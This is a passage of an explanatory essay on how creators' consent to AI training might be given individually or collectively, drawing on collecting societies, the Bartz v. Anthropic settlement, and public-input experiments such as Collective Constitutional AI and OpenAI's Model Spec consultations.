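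Personal data has a similar problem, because information about one person often reveals something about others. *Too Much Data* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a platform and two users whose data are almost perfectly correlated. The platform values information about each user at 1. The first user values her privacy at one half, so she sells. Her data reveals nearly everything about the second user, who now has little left to protect and will sell for almost nothing. The second user's data also reveals the first user's, so the first user's price falls too, and the platform gets both sets of data for about zero.

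If the second user values her privacy at no more than 1, this outcome is still efficient, although the platform takes nearly all the gain. But if she values it at 3, the platform gains 2 from knowing about both users while they lose a total of 3.5 in privacy, so the combined welfare of all three would be 1.5 higher without the market. Competition between platforms doesn't solve the problem and can make it worse.

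A low price for data is therefore poor evidence that people don't care about it. The same may be true of creative work. An illustrator whose style resembles that of 500 others may accept a small fee because the developer can learn the style from the others. Acemoglu and colleagues model predictions about people, not the training of generative models, so their results apply to her case only by analogy.

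They consider three remedies, none of which depends on asking people more often. A tax tailored to each person's effect on others would work in theory but is impractical. A uniform tax on data transactions might help under some conditions. They also propose having an intermediary remove the parts of the data that reveal information about other people before it shares the rest.

Data about one person can help other people as well as harm them. *The Privacy Externality of Disclosing Correlated Data* (Sun, 2026) models an insurer that can charge a customer either 3 or 1, and charges 3 only if it thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that she would pay it. If a retailer's data about one shopper raises that estimate for similar people from 30% to 40%, their price rises from 1 to 3, and if the data lowers the estimate from 40% to 30%, their price falls from 3 to 1.

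Sun finds that the best remedy is to let each affected customer decide whether the insurer may use the shopper's record to set that customer's price. This does better than a ban or free use, because customers who would gain can accept and those who would lose can refuse. The remedy is hard to extend to training, because a developer can't include a novel in one model's training data for the people the novel helps and exclude it for those it harms. It is more practical when someone uses a finished model to make a decision about a particular person.

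*A Relational Theory of Data Governance* (Viljoen, 2021) argues that companies collect data mainly to learn how people with shared characteristics behave. They then apply what they learn to everyone with those characteristics, including people who supplied no data. Individual rights over one's own data can't represent those people. Viljoen therefore calls for more democratic institutions that weigh the interests of whole populations, rather than treating the problem as one of personal control or personal profit.

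This argument is convincing about who is missing from a bargain between a developer and a creator. It is less helpful in choosing an aggregation rule, because a democratic body also has to decide whose votes count and how far they bind a minority. The argument applies most clearly to personal data, which is often used to predict what people will do. It applies less clearly to a novel, which a developer may want more for its prose than for any fact about novelists.

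Payment can also unexpectedly reduce a creator's sales. *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement* (Luo, Manzoor and colleagues, 2026) models a platform, much like a stock-photo site, that sells two creators' work alongside an AI generator trained on it. If the platform pays nothing for training, the weaker creator stays only while her work sells, so the platform keeps creators' prices low enough to preserve her sales and avoid losing her training data. If it has to share its AI revenue with her, she will stay for that income alone. The platform then raises the price of creators' work, and customers switch to the generator until she sells nothing.

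In this model, the generator has the same quality and price whether or not the platform pays for training. Both creators earn more when the platform pays, but customers are worse off. This compares paid training with unpaid training, so it doesn't show that creators gain from the generator's existence. The result also weakens if it takes customers enough effort to get what they want from the generator. Some of the 40 creators who agree in return for payment could still lose their audience.

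A right to refuse doesn't protect the two composers here, because the harm comes from someone else's agreement. They would need a joint rule against licensing, which would also bind a third composer who wanted to sell. Society may sometimes have good reason to limit what people can agree to, but those limits need their own justification, and they don't give a developer permission to use the work of people who refuse.

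### Is consent up for a vote?

Many creators would reject counting votes at all. *Dream machine* (2026) describes their simplest argument, that a song, book or photograph belongs to its maker in a way that copyright doesn't fully capture, and that training on it requires the maker's consent. On this view, the 55 creators who accept a paid licence can license only their own 55 works. Their majority gives them no authority over the other 45 creators, just as a majority of 99 would have no authority over the one who refused. Paying the 45 doesn't help, because they didn't offer their work for sale.

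Supporters of collective decisions can reply that the law already allows some uses even if the owner objects. In the United States, for example, a congregation can perform a musical work during a religious service without infringing copyright. They can add that people rarely have the time or knowledge to make every decision about their data well. The Mozilla Foundation accepts much of this but doesn't think individual consent should be abandoned. Decisions about data depend heavily on context, and a government also struggles to judge the risks and benefits for every group.

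The creators have the better argument about their own work. An exception for worship shows that a right can have limits, but not that other creators may waive it for its holder. The creators' argument is much weaker when someone wants to veto the use of a work that several people made, or to stop others from licensing their own work.

Guaranteeing every creator a minimum set of rights and deciding the rest by vote takes account of both points. Each creator can refuse for their own work, and those who remain vote on shared terms. Suppose that 25 of the 40 payment-seekers would accept $100 and the other 15 want $500. If the 55 willing creators vote for a standard fee of $100 and the 15 who wanted more leave, the developer gets 40 works for $4,000. With a $500 fee, it could have all 55 for $27,500. The 15 who leave lose a sale but keep control of their work, which they would lose under a compulsory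 licence.

Votes on shared terms can still produce cycles when there are three or more options. The organiser should therefore publish the order of voting, or the scoring method, before anyone knows how the others will vote. This won't satisfy all of Arrow's conditions, but it makes it harder to pick a procedure to get a particular result.

The right to refuse also has to protect people who do nothing. If refusing required a paid opt-out and one in five of the 45 refusers used it, the right would protect only 9 of them.

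## Can a collective body consent on creators' behalf?

A collective body can consent for creators who have authorised it to license AI training and who can leave if they dislike the terms. It has a much weaker claim to speak for anyone else, because it must treat their silence as agreement, as an opt-out does. But few creators will negotiate with an AI company themselves, so many would probably get no payment and have no say without a collective licence.

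### How a collective licence works

Collecting societies already license uses that are too small and numerous for individual deals, such as photocopying in schools. ALCS has paid writers £750 million this way since it began in 1977.

A writer or publisher first gives a collecting society a mandate to license certain uses of their work. An EU directive requires members to consent specifically to each right or category of rights that the society manages. It's debatable whether an old mandate for copying covers AI training, and *Licensing works for AI* (2026) examines whether Nordic societies' AI licences comply with the directive.

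The society and the developer then agree which works the licence covers, what the developer may do with them, for how long and at what price. The developer pays the society and can use every work in the licence without contacting each owner. The society deducts its costs and divides the rest among its members. It can base payments for radio songs on the number of plays, but nobody can easily measure how much a model learned from a particular essay, so for AI training the society needs a substitute such as the number or length of each member's works.

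Members can withdraw, and EU law limits the notice period to six months. Like a late opt-out, withdrawal doesn't affect models that are already trained.

### Covering people who never joined

Under an extended collective licence, a society that represents enough rightholders can also license the works of non-members, unless those non-members opt out. Nordic countries developed the idea in the 1960s, originally for broadcasting. For the 100 creators in the earlier example, such a licence would work like the paid opt-out, which used 36 works against their makers' wishes.

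The EU's 2019 copyright directive lets member states allow these licences if the society is "sufficiently representative" of people who own that type of work, treats non-members equally, publicises the licence, and lets anyone exclude their works easily at any time. The use must also be well defined, and individual permission must typically be impractical to get. Getting individual permission to train a general-purpose model is clearly impractical, but it's harder to call the training a well-defined use, since the finished model could be used for almost anything.

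In 2016 the Court of Justice rejected a French scheme that let a society license digital editions of out-of-print books unless their authors objected. The court accepted that consent can be implicit, but only if each author learns about the planned use and how to prevent it. This demanding test is a good one for AI training because many people don't know that they can opt out.

Spain came closest to trying an extended licence for AI. In November 2024 its culture ministry published a draft decree that would have let societies license non-members' works for training general-purpose models. Creators' groups objected, and the ministry withdrew the draft in January 2025.

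A compulsory licence removes even the chance to opt out. India's government proposed one in December 2025. Developers would be entitled to train on any lawfully accessed work but would owe statutory royalties, according to LiveLaw's *Centre Proposes Mandatory Blanket Licence for AI Training on Copyrighted Works* (2025). The committee behind the plan had rejected both a free exception and voluntary licensing. LexisNexis reported that a new body would collect the royalties, but only once a developer commercialises its model, and that the plan would probably require amending the Copyright Act.

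Delaying payment until commercialisation helps universities and start-ups, but it also means a company could train on a novel and owe its author nothing for years. Scaria (2026) criticises the plan as an "AI tax" in *An AI Tax in the Name of Copyright?*. The label fits because creators have no power to refuse, which makes the payment more like a tax than a sale. That doesn't make it a bad policy, but a developer that compensates creators this way can't claim to have their consent.

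### The licences on offer

The Copyright Licensing Agency (CLA) in Britain developed the most ambitious voluntary scheme for text, together with ALCS and Publishers' Licensing Services (PLS), which represents publishers. CLA first planned to launch it in the third quarter of 2025, but publishers could not opt in until March 2026. According to Wiggin's *AI and Publishing*, publishers choose which works to include and whether developers may use them for training, for fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) or as material a model looks up while answering. CLA has built a store of the content for developers to use.

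| Scheme | Whose work it covers | What developers pay | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK generative AI licence | Publishers that opt in | A fee, amount not public | Open to publishers since March 2026 |
| Music licence from STIM, Sweden | STIM's songwriters and music publishers | Fees and a share of revenue | Launched in September 2025 with one start-up, Songfox |
| Internet Licensing Collective | Publishers that join | A fee tied to revenue, amount not public | Yahoo signed in November 2026 |
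| Spain's draft decree | Members, and non-members who don't opt out | Left to negotiation | Withdrawn in January 2025 |
| India's proposal | Everyone whose work is lawfully accessible | Royalties after commercialisation | Proposed in December 2025 |

None of these schemes yet has a published training licence with any of the largest AI developers. *New AI licensing scheme to help smaller publishers strike deals with platforms* (Tobitt, 2026) reported that CLA was still in early discussions with AI companies when the UK scheme opened. Yahoo's licence covers an AI search engine. *Yahoo becomes first licensee of 'Spotify-like' collective AI content licensing model* (Guaglione, 2026) reported that the collective's co-founder compares the model to Spotify but says that "a song is a song is a song", while web content varies much more.

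There isn't much of a going rate either. Germany's music society, GEMA, proposed in 2024 that AI music companies pay 30% of their net revenue. Guaglione reports that Mather Economics put the possible value of collective licensing at 15% to 35% of AI companies' revenue. GEMA's figure is an opening bid and Mather's is a model's estimate, so neither is a reliable guide to what creators would be paid.

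### Who belongs and who decides

Four organisations own CLA. ALCS belongs to its roughly 130,000 members, and PLS belongs to four publishers' trade bodies. The other two, DACS and PICSEL, represent visual artists and have stayed out of the AI licence for now, as DACS's Reema Selhi told a House of Lords committee in December 2025. A picture can appear in a book, on its cover or in somebody's photo of a gallery wall, and DACS can't work out what to license until developers disclose where they found the picture. The photographer in the earlier example would therefore get nothing from the UK scheme, even if a magazine licensed the article that the portrait illustrates.

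CLA's lawyer told the same committee that the industry seemed to support the licence. It is less clear how many authors had explicitly agreed to it. Even if everyone who answered the ALCS survey had been a member, the 48% who supported a training licence would make up only about 5% of the membership. ALCS can reasonably say that more respondents supported the licence than opposed it, but it can't infer a mandate from the roughly nine tenths of members who didn't answer. Publishers Weekly also reported that 72% of respondents preferred to keep opt-out rights.

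Representatives can misjudge their members. On 15 October 2026 the chief executive of the Society of Authors, a British trade union for writers, argued for industry-wide standards on AI in publishing (Ganley 2026, *CEO Blog*). Six days later the society withdrew from a charter on ethical AI use to listen to members' concerns (Davis 2026, *Charter of Ethical AI Use in the Creative Industries*). The charter wasn't a training licence, but it is encouraging that members noticed what their society had signed and got it to withdraw. People outside the society had no similar way to influence its decision.

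Those outsiders include most of the people whose writing is on the web. According to The Freelance's *Time to claim cash for copying of your words* (2026), journalists can claim payment for an article through ALCS only if they supply the serial number of the magazine or journal that published it, and newspaper articles don't count. Someone who has answered gardening questions on a forum for ten years has no serial number to supply. Foreign authors are better off if their own country has a society that exchanges payments with others, or if they join ALCS directly. About 82% of the money in ALCS's September 2026 payments went to the UK and 11% to the United States, based on figures in its *September 2026 distribution* (2026).

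The size of a society's membership is therefore a poor test of whether it is representative. A developer should compare the members with the owners of each type of work it wants, because a society could represent most professional novelists but hardly any bloggers. The developer should also ask whether members specifically authorised AI training, how many took part in that decision, and whether authors and publishers approved it separately. If the licence covers non-members, the society should be able to show that they heard about it in time to opt out.

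### When publishers sign for authors

Authors and publishers need separate votes because they can gain and lose very different amounts from the same deal. HarperCollins was apparently the first of the five biggest trade publishers to offer an AI licence, according to Publishers Weekly (2024). It offered $5,000 a title, split equally with each author who opted in. If 1,000 authors accepted for one book each, HarperCollins would receive $2.5 million and each author $2,500. The publisher could spread its risk over the whole catalogue, while an author whose next novel competes with a chatbot might lose far more than the fee.

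The Authors Guild, which represents American writers, praised HarperCollins for asking authors' permission but thought half the money was far too much for the publisher. In its view, the value of a training licence comes from the author's expression, so the publisher should keep only something like an agent's commission. Publishers can reply that they edited the book, paid an advance and found the buyer. That may justify a share of the money, but it doesn't let them license the book for training if their contract doesn't grant that right.

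Some academic publishers signed AI deals covering all their contributors without consulting them, while others sent each author an agreement to accept or decline, according to the Boston College Law Library. The University of Sheffield's *Generative Artificial Intelligence (genAI) and your rights as an academic author* explains that some publishers are now writing to authors because older contracts may not mention AI training. If a contract is broad enough, the publisher may have the legal power to license a book even if its author objects, but the Authors Guild wants authors to have the final say even then.

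The UK scheme leaves this conflict partly unresolved. It lets publishers control which works are included, and Wiggin's account describes no equivalent control for authors. ALCS's involvement should help authors get a share of the fees, but authors who don't want their work used in training need a veto more than they need payment. HarperCollins's deal is a better model in this respect, because the publisher negotiated one set of terms and each author could still refuse them.

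### What the Anthropic settlement shows about silence

In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, the book piracy case, a few authors and their companies represented the owners of 482,460 books. A judge appointed them without a vote by the owners, and the result bound everyone in the class who didn't opt out.

According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026), owners had claimed payment for 440,490 books, or 91.3%, by April 2026. The court counted 350 valid opt-outs covering 1,802 books, about 0.4%. The owners of the remaining books, roughly 40,000 or 8%, neither claimed payment nor opted out. They gave up the same legal claims as the owners who sought payment, but so far receive nothing.

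This claim rate is far above the roughly 10% typical of class actions, according to the Authors Guild's *Anthropic Settlement Update*, which also notes that this settlement's rate was still 54% eleven days before the deadline. The administrator had sent notices, then reminders, to almost 600,000 potential class members. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) estimates that each book was worth about $3,127 after deductions. Rightholders evidently do respond when someone locates them, sends reminders and offers enough money.

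The 0.4% does not measure the share of authors who object to AI training. The settlement paid for past copying, including from pirate libraries, and gave Anthropic no licence for the future. Even an author who hates AI had good reason to take the money, because opting out meant giving up about $3,000 for the chance to bring an expensive lawsuit. The 91.3% also counts books rather than people, and it includes books that only a publisher claimed.

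Some authors never had a fair chance to decide whether to opt out. One co-author, who lives in Mexico and speaks Spanish, couldn't understand the notice, learned of the settlement from a friend the day after the deadline, and then had a stroke. The judge accepted her late opt-out and her nephew's but refused the other late requests. Many more authors were never in the class. The pirate libraries held around seven million works, and most were excluded because they were foreign or had no US copyright registration, as Writer Beware's *Anthropic Copyright Settlement* (2026) explains. Those authors can still sue, although US law generally denies them the fixed damages that made the case so valuable.

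Publishers and authors are also disputing how to split the settlement money. A textbook authors' association complained to the court in October 2026 that some publishers were claiming 85% to 95% of a book's share, and that many authors had lost their contracts and couldn't afford lawyers. The court has not ruled on these allegations, according to PayAuthors' *Textbook and Academic Authors Association tells the Bartz judge the settlement's claim-dispute* (2026). The first payments, of about 70% of each award, were due in the week of 23 November, according to the Anthropic Copyright Settlement website.

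Class representatives do have one advantage over the other agents who decide for creators, which is that a judge checks their work.

| Who decides | How they got the role | What happens to people who do nothing | Who can overrule them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform | People signed up to host or post their work | The platform's setting applies | The user, if there is a switch |
| Publisher | Authors signed a contract | It depends on the contract | The author, if the contract allows it |
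| Collecting society | Members joined | Non-members stay out, unless the licence is extended | Members, by voting or leaving |
| Class representatives | A judge appointed them | The settlement binds them | The judge, or anyone who opts out in time |

In *Bartz*, the lawyers first asked for $300 million in fees and got about $101.5 million, according to Authors Alliance's *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement Receives Final Approval* (2026). No outsider routinely reviews a platform's default the way a court reviews a class settlement. But class actions are a poor tool for licensing future training. In 2011 another US judge rejected a settlement that would have let Google sell digital copies of books unless their owners opted out, partly because it went well beyond resolving past claims.

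### Is collective consent worth having?

The best argument for collective consent is bargaining power, since a developer would struggle if every photographer withheld their work at once. A collective body also spreads the cost of negotiating among its members, and a writer who would never get round to approaching an AI company can join by filling in one form.

Bargaining power depends on whether the developer needs permission, though. DACS found that 84% of 1,000 artists would license their work for payment, and it approached almost every company that makes image generators. Many replied that they would wait for the government's decision on copyright, and none wanted to pay for its collection of 200,000 high-quality images. Selhi said this was because they could get pictures elsewhere for free. Anthropic, by contrast, agreed to pay four times the legal minimum of $750 a book when it faced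 a trial over piracy. In March 2026, a House of Lords committee recommended that the government rule out a copyright exception with an opt-out and put licensing first. That policy would give the societies much more bargaining power.

Under collective licensing, writers no longer have to find a developer, but inertia can still keep them from joining the society, registering their work and meeting its deadlines. Those who don't do these things may lose the payment even though the developer can still use their work. Societies can reduce the problem by searching for missing owners and holding their money for several years, and the *Bartz* claim rate suggests that this effort helps.

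Small payments are a more common complaint. Of the 31,569 members ALCS paid in September 2026, 60.6% received between £10 and £100, and only 0.4% received more than £10,000. AI licences could pay better than photocopying, but a fee divided among hundreds of thousands of works will disappoint most people, including the Australian authors who wanted at least $1,000 per work. Someone who only mildly objects to training may still find £50 better than nothing, but it doesn't resolve the objection of someone who would refuse at any price.

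Another risk is that the societies become hard to replace. A society makes its money by selling licences, so it has little reason to advise members to refuse, and a single national body like the one India proposes would leave unhappy creators with no alternative. It would help to have competing societies, to let members make their own deals, as the UK scheme does, and to publish the costs each society deducts and how many members have agreed to each use.

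The most serious objection is that a collective licence can include people's work by default even when they object. Extended licences do this, and compulsory ones don't even let people leave. A voluntary licence avoids the problem if it covers only works whose authors have agreed, so a developer that wants consent should buy voluntary licences and exclude non-members' work unless they have given it permission directly. An extended licence is easier to defend for old works whose owners can't be found, as long as any owner who turns up later can get paid and leave.

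Licensing through collecting societies would give developers a lot of professional writing and music, but very little of what amateurs have put on the web. No collecting society can license, for example, ten years of gardening advice from people who have never thought of themselves as rightholders.

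## How have public views been turned into rules for model behaviour?

Anthropic and OpenAI each asked about a thousand people how a chatbot should behave, then changed a small part of their rules. Each company set the questions and made the final decision on what to adopt.

Permission to train a model on a work doesn't settle what the model may do afterwards. A model trained on the portrait of the street musician might generate new pictures in the photographer's style. One trained on a novel might reproduce a page of it, and one trained on thousands of newspaper columns needs a way to respond when a user asks whether abortion should be legal.

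Developers can restrict a model's imitation of artists' styles separately from choosing its training data. When OpenAI announced its image generator DALL-E 3 in 2023, it offered artists an opt-out from the training of future models. It also said that DALL-E 3 would decline requests for images in the style of a living artist, which helps artists who never heard of the opt-out. Many creators would value such a rule, since most of the writers ALCS surveyed worried about AI copying their style.

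Decisions about model behaviour also differ from decisions about data in who has a claim to be heard. A majority of novelists can't give away someone else's novel. The case for consulting the public is much stronger for behaviour, because nobody owns a chatbot's default answer on abortion and it reaches millions of people. A picture in a living artist's style is harder to classify, because anyone may have a view on imitation but one identifiable person bears most of the harm.

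### Three kinds of pluralism

People who want models to reflect disagreement can mean quite different things by it. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, define three:

- **Overton pluralism** means presenting the whole range of reasonable answers. The name comes from the "Overton window", the range of ideas that the public finds acceptable. An answer counts as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a large part of the population would agree with it.
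- **Steerable pluralism** means adapting to a chosen viewpoint, such as a culture, a political outlook or a school of philosophy.
- **Distributional pluralism** means giving each answer as often as a particular population would give it.

Suppose a user asks for a harbour scene in the style of a living painter, and 60% of the public think this is acceptable. An Overton-pluralistic model, which presents every reasonable view, could explain why people disagree and perhaps suggest the style of a long-dead painter instead. But it still has to either make the picture or refuse. This approach works well for advice, but much less well for an action that one side thinks is wrong.

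A steerable model must be told whose viewpoint to adopt. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) counts personalisation, where the model follows its user's values, as steerable pluralism. Here, the user would get the picture without the painter having any say. A developer could instead make the model follow the painter's wishes, which is roughly what Hutiri and colleagues' consent registry would do.

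A distributionally pluralistic model would make the picture in 60% of attempts. A user who asked three times would have about a 94% chance (1 − 0.4³) of getting it at least once, so the painter's objection would rarely prevent it. Sorensen and colleagues mainly recommend this kind of pluralism for simulating populations, for example to pilot a survey. They also warn that such a model repeats harmful opinions as often as people hold them.

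Depending on the definition, a developer still has to decide which answers are reasonable, which viewpoints a user may choose, or which population the model should match. Sorensen and colleagues don't claim to settle these questions. They criticise standard training for fitting models to an average preference and treating disagreement as noise, and they present early evidence that such training makes models less distributionally pluralistic.

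### Three experiments

Most of the practical evidence comes from three experiments. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes one by Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, an organisation that works on public participation in AI. OpenAI reported its first large study in *Collective alignment* (2025), and *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) builds on that study.

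| | Huang and colleagues | OpenAI | Hitzig and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 1,002 US adults | About 1,000 people in 19 countries | The same 1,000 or so, then 982 people for a check |
| Task | Vote on statements and add new ones | Rank four answers to a prompt and explain why | Rate and write criteria for a good answer |
| How the researchers combined the replies | Agreement across opinion groups | Comparison with OpenAI's existing rules | Average ratings |
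| Product | An experimental model | Changes to OpenAI's rules | A public dataset |

### Collective Constitutional AI

Anthropic trains its models partly with a method called Constitutional AI. In the version used here, a model writes two answers to a prompt, and a model then picks the one that better fits a written principle, such as "Choose the response that is most respectful". Many such choices are used to train the final model. The principles make up the constitution, so the public can in theory change a model's behaviour by changing them.

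The participants used Polis, a website where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements. They had to cast at least 30 votes (or vote on everything available) before they could add a statement. The researchers supplied 21 initial statements and the participants contributed 1,127. The researchers then removed duplicates, nonsense, abuse and anything they judged irrelevant, which left 275.

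Software then sorted the participants into two groups by how they had voted, one with about 65% of them and the other with about 35%. To score a statement, the researchers multiplied the estimated share of each group that agreed with it:

group-aware consensus = (share of group A agreeing) × (share of group B agreeing)

This protects the smaller group from being outvoted. If 95% of group A and 50% of group B agree with a statement, it has about 79% support overall but scores only 0.48. A statement with 86% support in each group scores 0.74. The researchers' cut-off was about 0.72, so they would have rejected the first statement and accepted the second.

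*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process still involves "a kind of rule by the majority". This oversimplifies the scoring, which rejects many statements that most people support, but it holds for any minority that the software doesn't identify as a group. If 10% of each group opposes a statement and everyone else agrees, the statement scores 0.81 and enters the constitution. Disabled people, for instance, could all vote the same way on a statement about disability without affecting the result.

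The researchers based the cut-off on Anthropic's existing constitution, which contained 95 distinct ideas. They took the highest-scoring public statements until they had 95 ideas as well. This was meant to make the two constitutions comparable and the training more likely to work, which is sensible for an experiment, but it also meant that the number of ideas in a company's document determined how many of the public's ideas were included.

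About half the concepts in the two constitutions overlapped. The public's version put more emphasis on objectivity and access for disabled people, and more often described behaviour to encourage than behaviour to avoid.

Huang and colleagues then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. The models scored almost the same on tests of general knowledge (72.3% for the public model and 72.4% for the other) and school mathematics (85.6% and 85.2%). The public model showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test, with a comparatively large improvement on disability. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public model explained the evidence, while the other refused to answer.

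The public model's answers to political survey questions matched the opinions of Americans slightly less well, by two to three percentage points for every group from very conservative to very liberal. Huang and colleagues think this is because it declined to give an opinion more often, probably because of the public's principles on impartiality. If they are right, a representative sample of Americans produced a model less representative of American opinion because people's political opinions are a poor guide to what they want a chatbot to say about politics.

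The experiment's sample excluded people who weren't familiar with generative AI, and the survey company couldn't balance it by race. Nobody measured directly whether the public model obeyed its principles, and *C3AI* (2025) noted that researchers had yet to investigate how closely models trained this way follow individual principles. The experiment's researchers also dropped the statement "The AI should report illegal activity" as irrelevant because a chatbot couldn't report anything. An AI agent with access to email can report illegal activity, so a new consultation would have to put that statement to a vote.

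The high level of agreement also needs careful interpretation. The median statement scored 0.25 on a scale from 0 (everyone votes the same way) to 1 (an even split). A statement would get that score if 85% of people agreed and 10% disagreed. Huang and colleagues take this as a sign of common ground. There surely is some, but participants voted on each statement separately and never had to choose between two they liked. Most people can agree that a model should be helpful and harmless, but their votes don't show which they would put first in the difficult cases where it can't be both.

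When Anthropic released Claude 3 in March 2024, it said it had added one principle from this research, on respect for disability rights, to Claude's constitution. It didn't adopt the public constitution as a whole.

### What OpenAI accepted and declined

The Model Spec is OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. Pilot studies with about 1,000 people, who were not broadly representative, informed some of the changes announced in *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025). Instead of reading the Spec, each participant in the larger study that followed reviewed 5 to 20 invented prompts on sensitive subjects, ranked four possible answers to each, and explained their choices.

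To compare these rankings with the Spec, OpenAI had its own model GPT-5 Thinking rank the same answers according to the Spec's text. People agreed with the model about 80% of the time. They agreed most on honesty, fairness and objectivity, and least on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of conspiracy theories and pseudoscience.

The 80% figure is only indirect evidence that people agree with the Spec. OpenAI acknowledges that the model had already been trained on data about human preferences, which probably affected how it interpreted the rules. Some of the agreement may therefore have appeared even if the Spec had been worded differently.

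Researchers and AI models turned the disagreements into proposed amendments, and OpenAI's internal reviewers decided which to adopt. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a consultancy's summary of the study, lists three outcomes:

| Subject | What participants wanted | OpenAI's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Political content for a broad audience | Clearer permission | Adopted: allowed whatever the politician, party or campaign, unless it exploits people's characteristics to manipulate them |
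| Political content tailored to particular people | Many wanted more of it | Declined because of the risk of mass targeting |
| Erotica for consenting adults | A large share supported it | Deferred until OpenAI had better safeguards |

The adopted change mostly clarified something the Spec already allowed, while the other two would have loosened its restrictions. OpenAI had a good reason to be cautious about tailored political messages. A participant who judges one conversation can't see how a million similar ones would affect an election, and the people those messages would target weren't part of the conversation.

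But a company that can overrule the public could do so for bad reasons, and because OpenAI's review was internal, outsiders can't check whether commercial concerns played a part. OpenAI also says that proposals to change rules higher in the Spec's hierarchy are less likely to succeed, so the public has the least influence over the rules that users can't change. The company never asked the participants whether the final wording reflected what they meant.

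Participants also had to be able to read English, and about a third lived in the United States. This seriously limits a study of contested values, although the study still covered a wider range of countries than the American experiment.

### What happens to disagreement

A summary can hide conflicts between participants' criteria. Hitzig and colleagues collected about 15,000 criteria for 986 prompts and released them in two versions. CoVal-full keeps the conflicting criteria, while CoVal-core keeps up to four highly rated criteria for each prompt that are compatible with one another.

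One prompt asked about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal. In the full version, one criterion called for relevant Islamic context, while another called for the model to keep to economics and leave out moral or religious commentary unless the user wanted it. The core version includes neither criterion, but it does call for the model to mention how polygyny affects gender equality. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that the core version often reflects the dominant views among their participants.

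Even the full version involves choices about how to weight ratings. Participants rated criteria from −10 to 10, and the researchers multiplied each criterion's average rating by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. A criterion rated by 16 people therefore counts twice as much as one with the same average from a single person. Participants could also write their own criteria, but nobody else saw or rated them, so these started at a disadvantage to the criteria the researchers supplied.

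To test the criteria, the researchers asked 982 people, 297 of them new to the project, to rank fresh answers to 140 of the prompts. When two answers had different scores, people preferred the higher-scoring one a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The scores matched about 75% of the comparisons in the group's combined ranking. A developer that follows such scores will get closer to what a group wants on average, but will still often give an individual the answer they like less.

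### What social choice theory can add

All these experiments needed an aggregation rule, and ordinary training needs one too. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, a scoring function learns to predict their choices, and the model then trains to produce answers with high scores. Siththaranjan and colleagues showed in 2023 that when people disagree for reasons the data doesn't record, this procedure in effect uses the Borda count, a voting rule that developers had not chosen.

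The choice matters because developers also produce the candidates. Suppose 60 people prefer answer A to answer B and 40 prefer B, so A wins. The developer then adds a near-copy of B that everyone ranks just below B. If first place earns two points and second place earns one, A gets 120 points and B gets 140, so B wins although nobody has changed their mind. Theorists call a rule that avoids this problem "independent of clones". A language model can easily generate near-copies by accident, so the problem is more pressing in AI training than in most elections.

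Conitzer and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, argue that developers should use social choice theory to decide who gives feedback, what kind, and how to combine and use it. They also think the theory needs new work before it fits AI. One difficulty is that voters in an election choose from a short list, while a model can produce endless different answers to prompts that nobody has voted on. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), a survey of the research since then, likewise concludes that classical social choice alone misses distinctive features of the problem.

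Social choice theory is most useful for showing what a rule does, such as rewarding near-copies of an option or ignoring a small minority. Arrow's theorem shows that the theory can't supply a perfect rule. No theorem establishes whether the voters on a question about imitating painters should be American adults, ChatGPT users or painters, and that choice could easily decide the result.

### Who writes the rules now

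OpenAI published a new version of the Model Spec on 29 October 2026. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the values are faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI writes the Spec, which allows steerable pluralism, as described above, within limits the company sets. Developers who build on OpenAI's models can give instructions within those limits, and users can give instructions within whatever the developers allow.

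Mowshowitz (2026), a writer on AI, compared the new text with the old in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found them similar in philosophy and practice. He thinks the five values are hard to dispute but often conflict, and complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. The same criticism applies to public consultations that cover one principle at a time.

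Anthropic's constitution has changed a lot since the Polis experiment. It used to be a list of short principles for comparing answers. The version published in January 2026 is a long essay that explains how Anthropic wants Claude to think and behave. Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character and virtue with the Model Spec's rules of action. Anthropic said it had sought comments from outside experts and earlier Claude models, a much narrower group than a representative sample of the public. The Polis experiment would also be harder to repeat now, because people can vote on one-line principles far more easily than on an essay whose parts depend on one another.

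OpenAI has said more about involving the public. *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes collective alignment as a way to help keep humanity in control of how AI behaves, and OpenAI researchers wrote in a 2026 post on beneficial traits that deciding which values AI should have requires "societal deliberation and collective input". Yet *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains the October update by saying that the company's models are becoming more capable and increasingly face situations their instructions don't cover. This is a reasonable motive for a revision, but it comes from the developer rather than the public.

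Other companies have begun to publish similar documents. Kembery, Lambert and colleagues (2026) found little independent guidance on how to write them and proposed some in *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs*. No common standard requires a developer to consult anyone or to explain why it rejected what people told it.

### Sora 2 and the owners of famous characters

Rightholders changed one of OpenAI's rules much faster than any survey has. OpenAI launched Sora 2, a video generator with its own social app, on 30 September 2025. The app let real people decide whether others could use their likeness, but studios had to opt out if they didn't want their fictional characters in users' videos. The app soon filled with familiar cartoon figures.

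On 3 October OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that rightholders would get more detailed control over their characters, similar to the opt-in for people's likenesses. They would be able to specify how a character could be used or forbid its use altogether. Altman also said that OpenAI planned to share revenue with participating rightholders, and warned that some unwanted videos would still get through.

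The new policy applied only to Sora's output. A studio could use it to keep a character out of new videos, but not to remove its films from the data the model had already learned from. That may be enough for a company that mainly wants to stop unlicensed cartoons, but it doesn't help someone who objects to the training itself.

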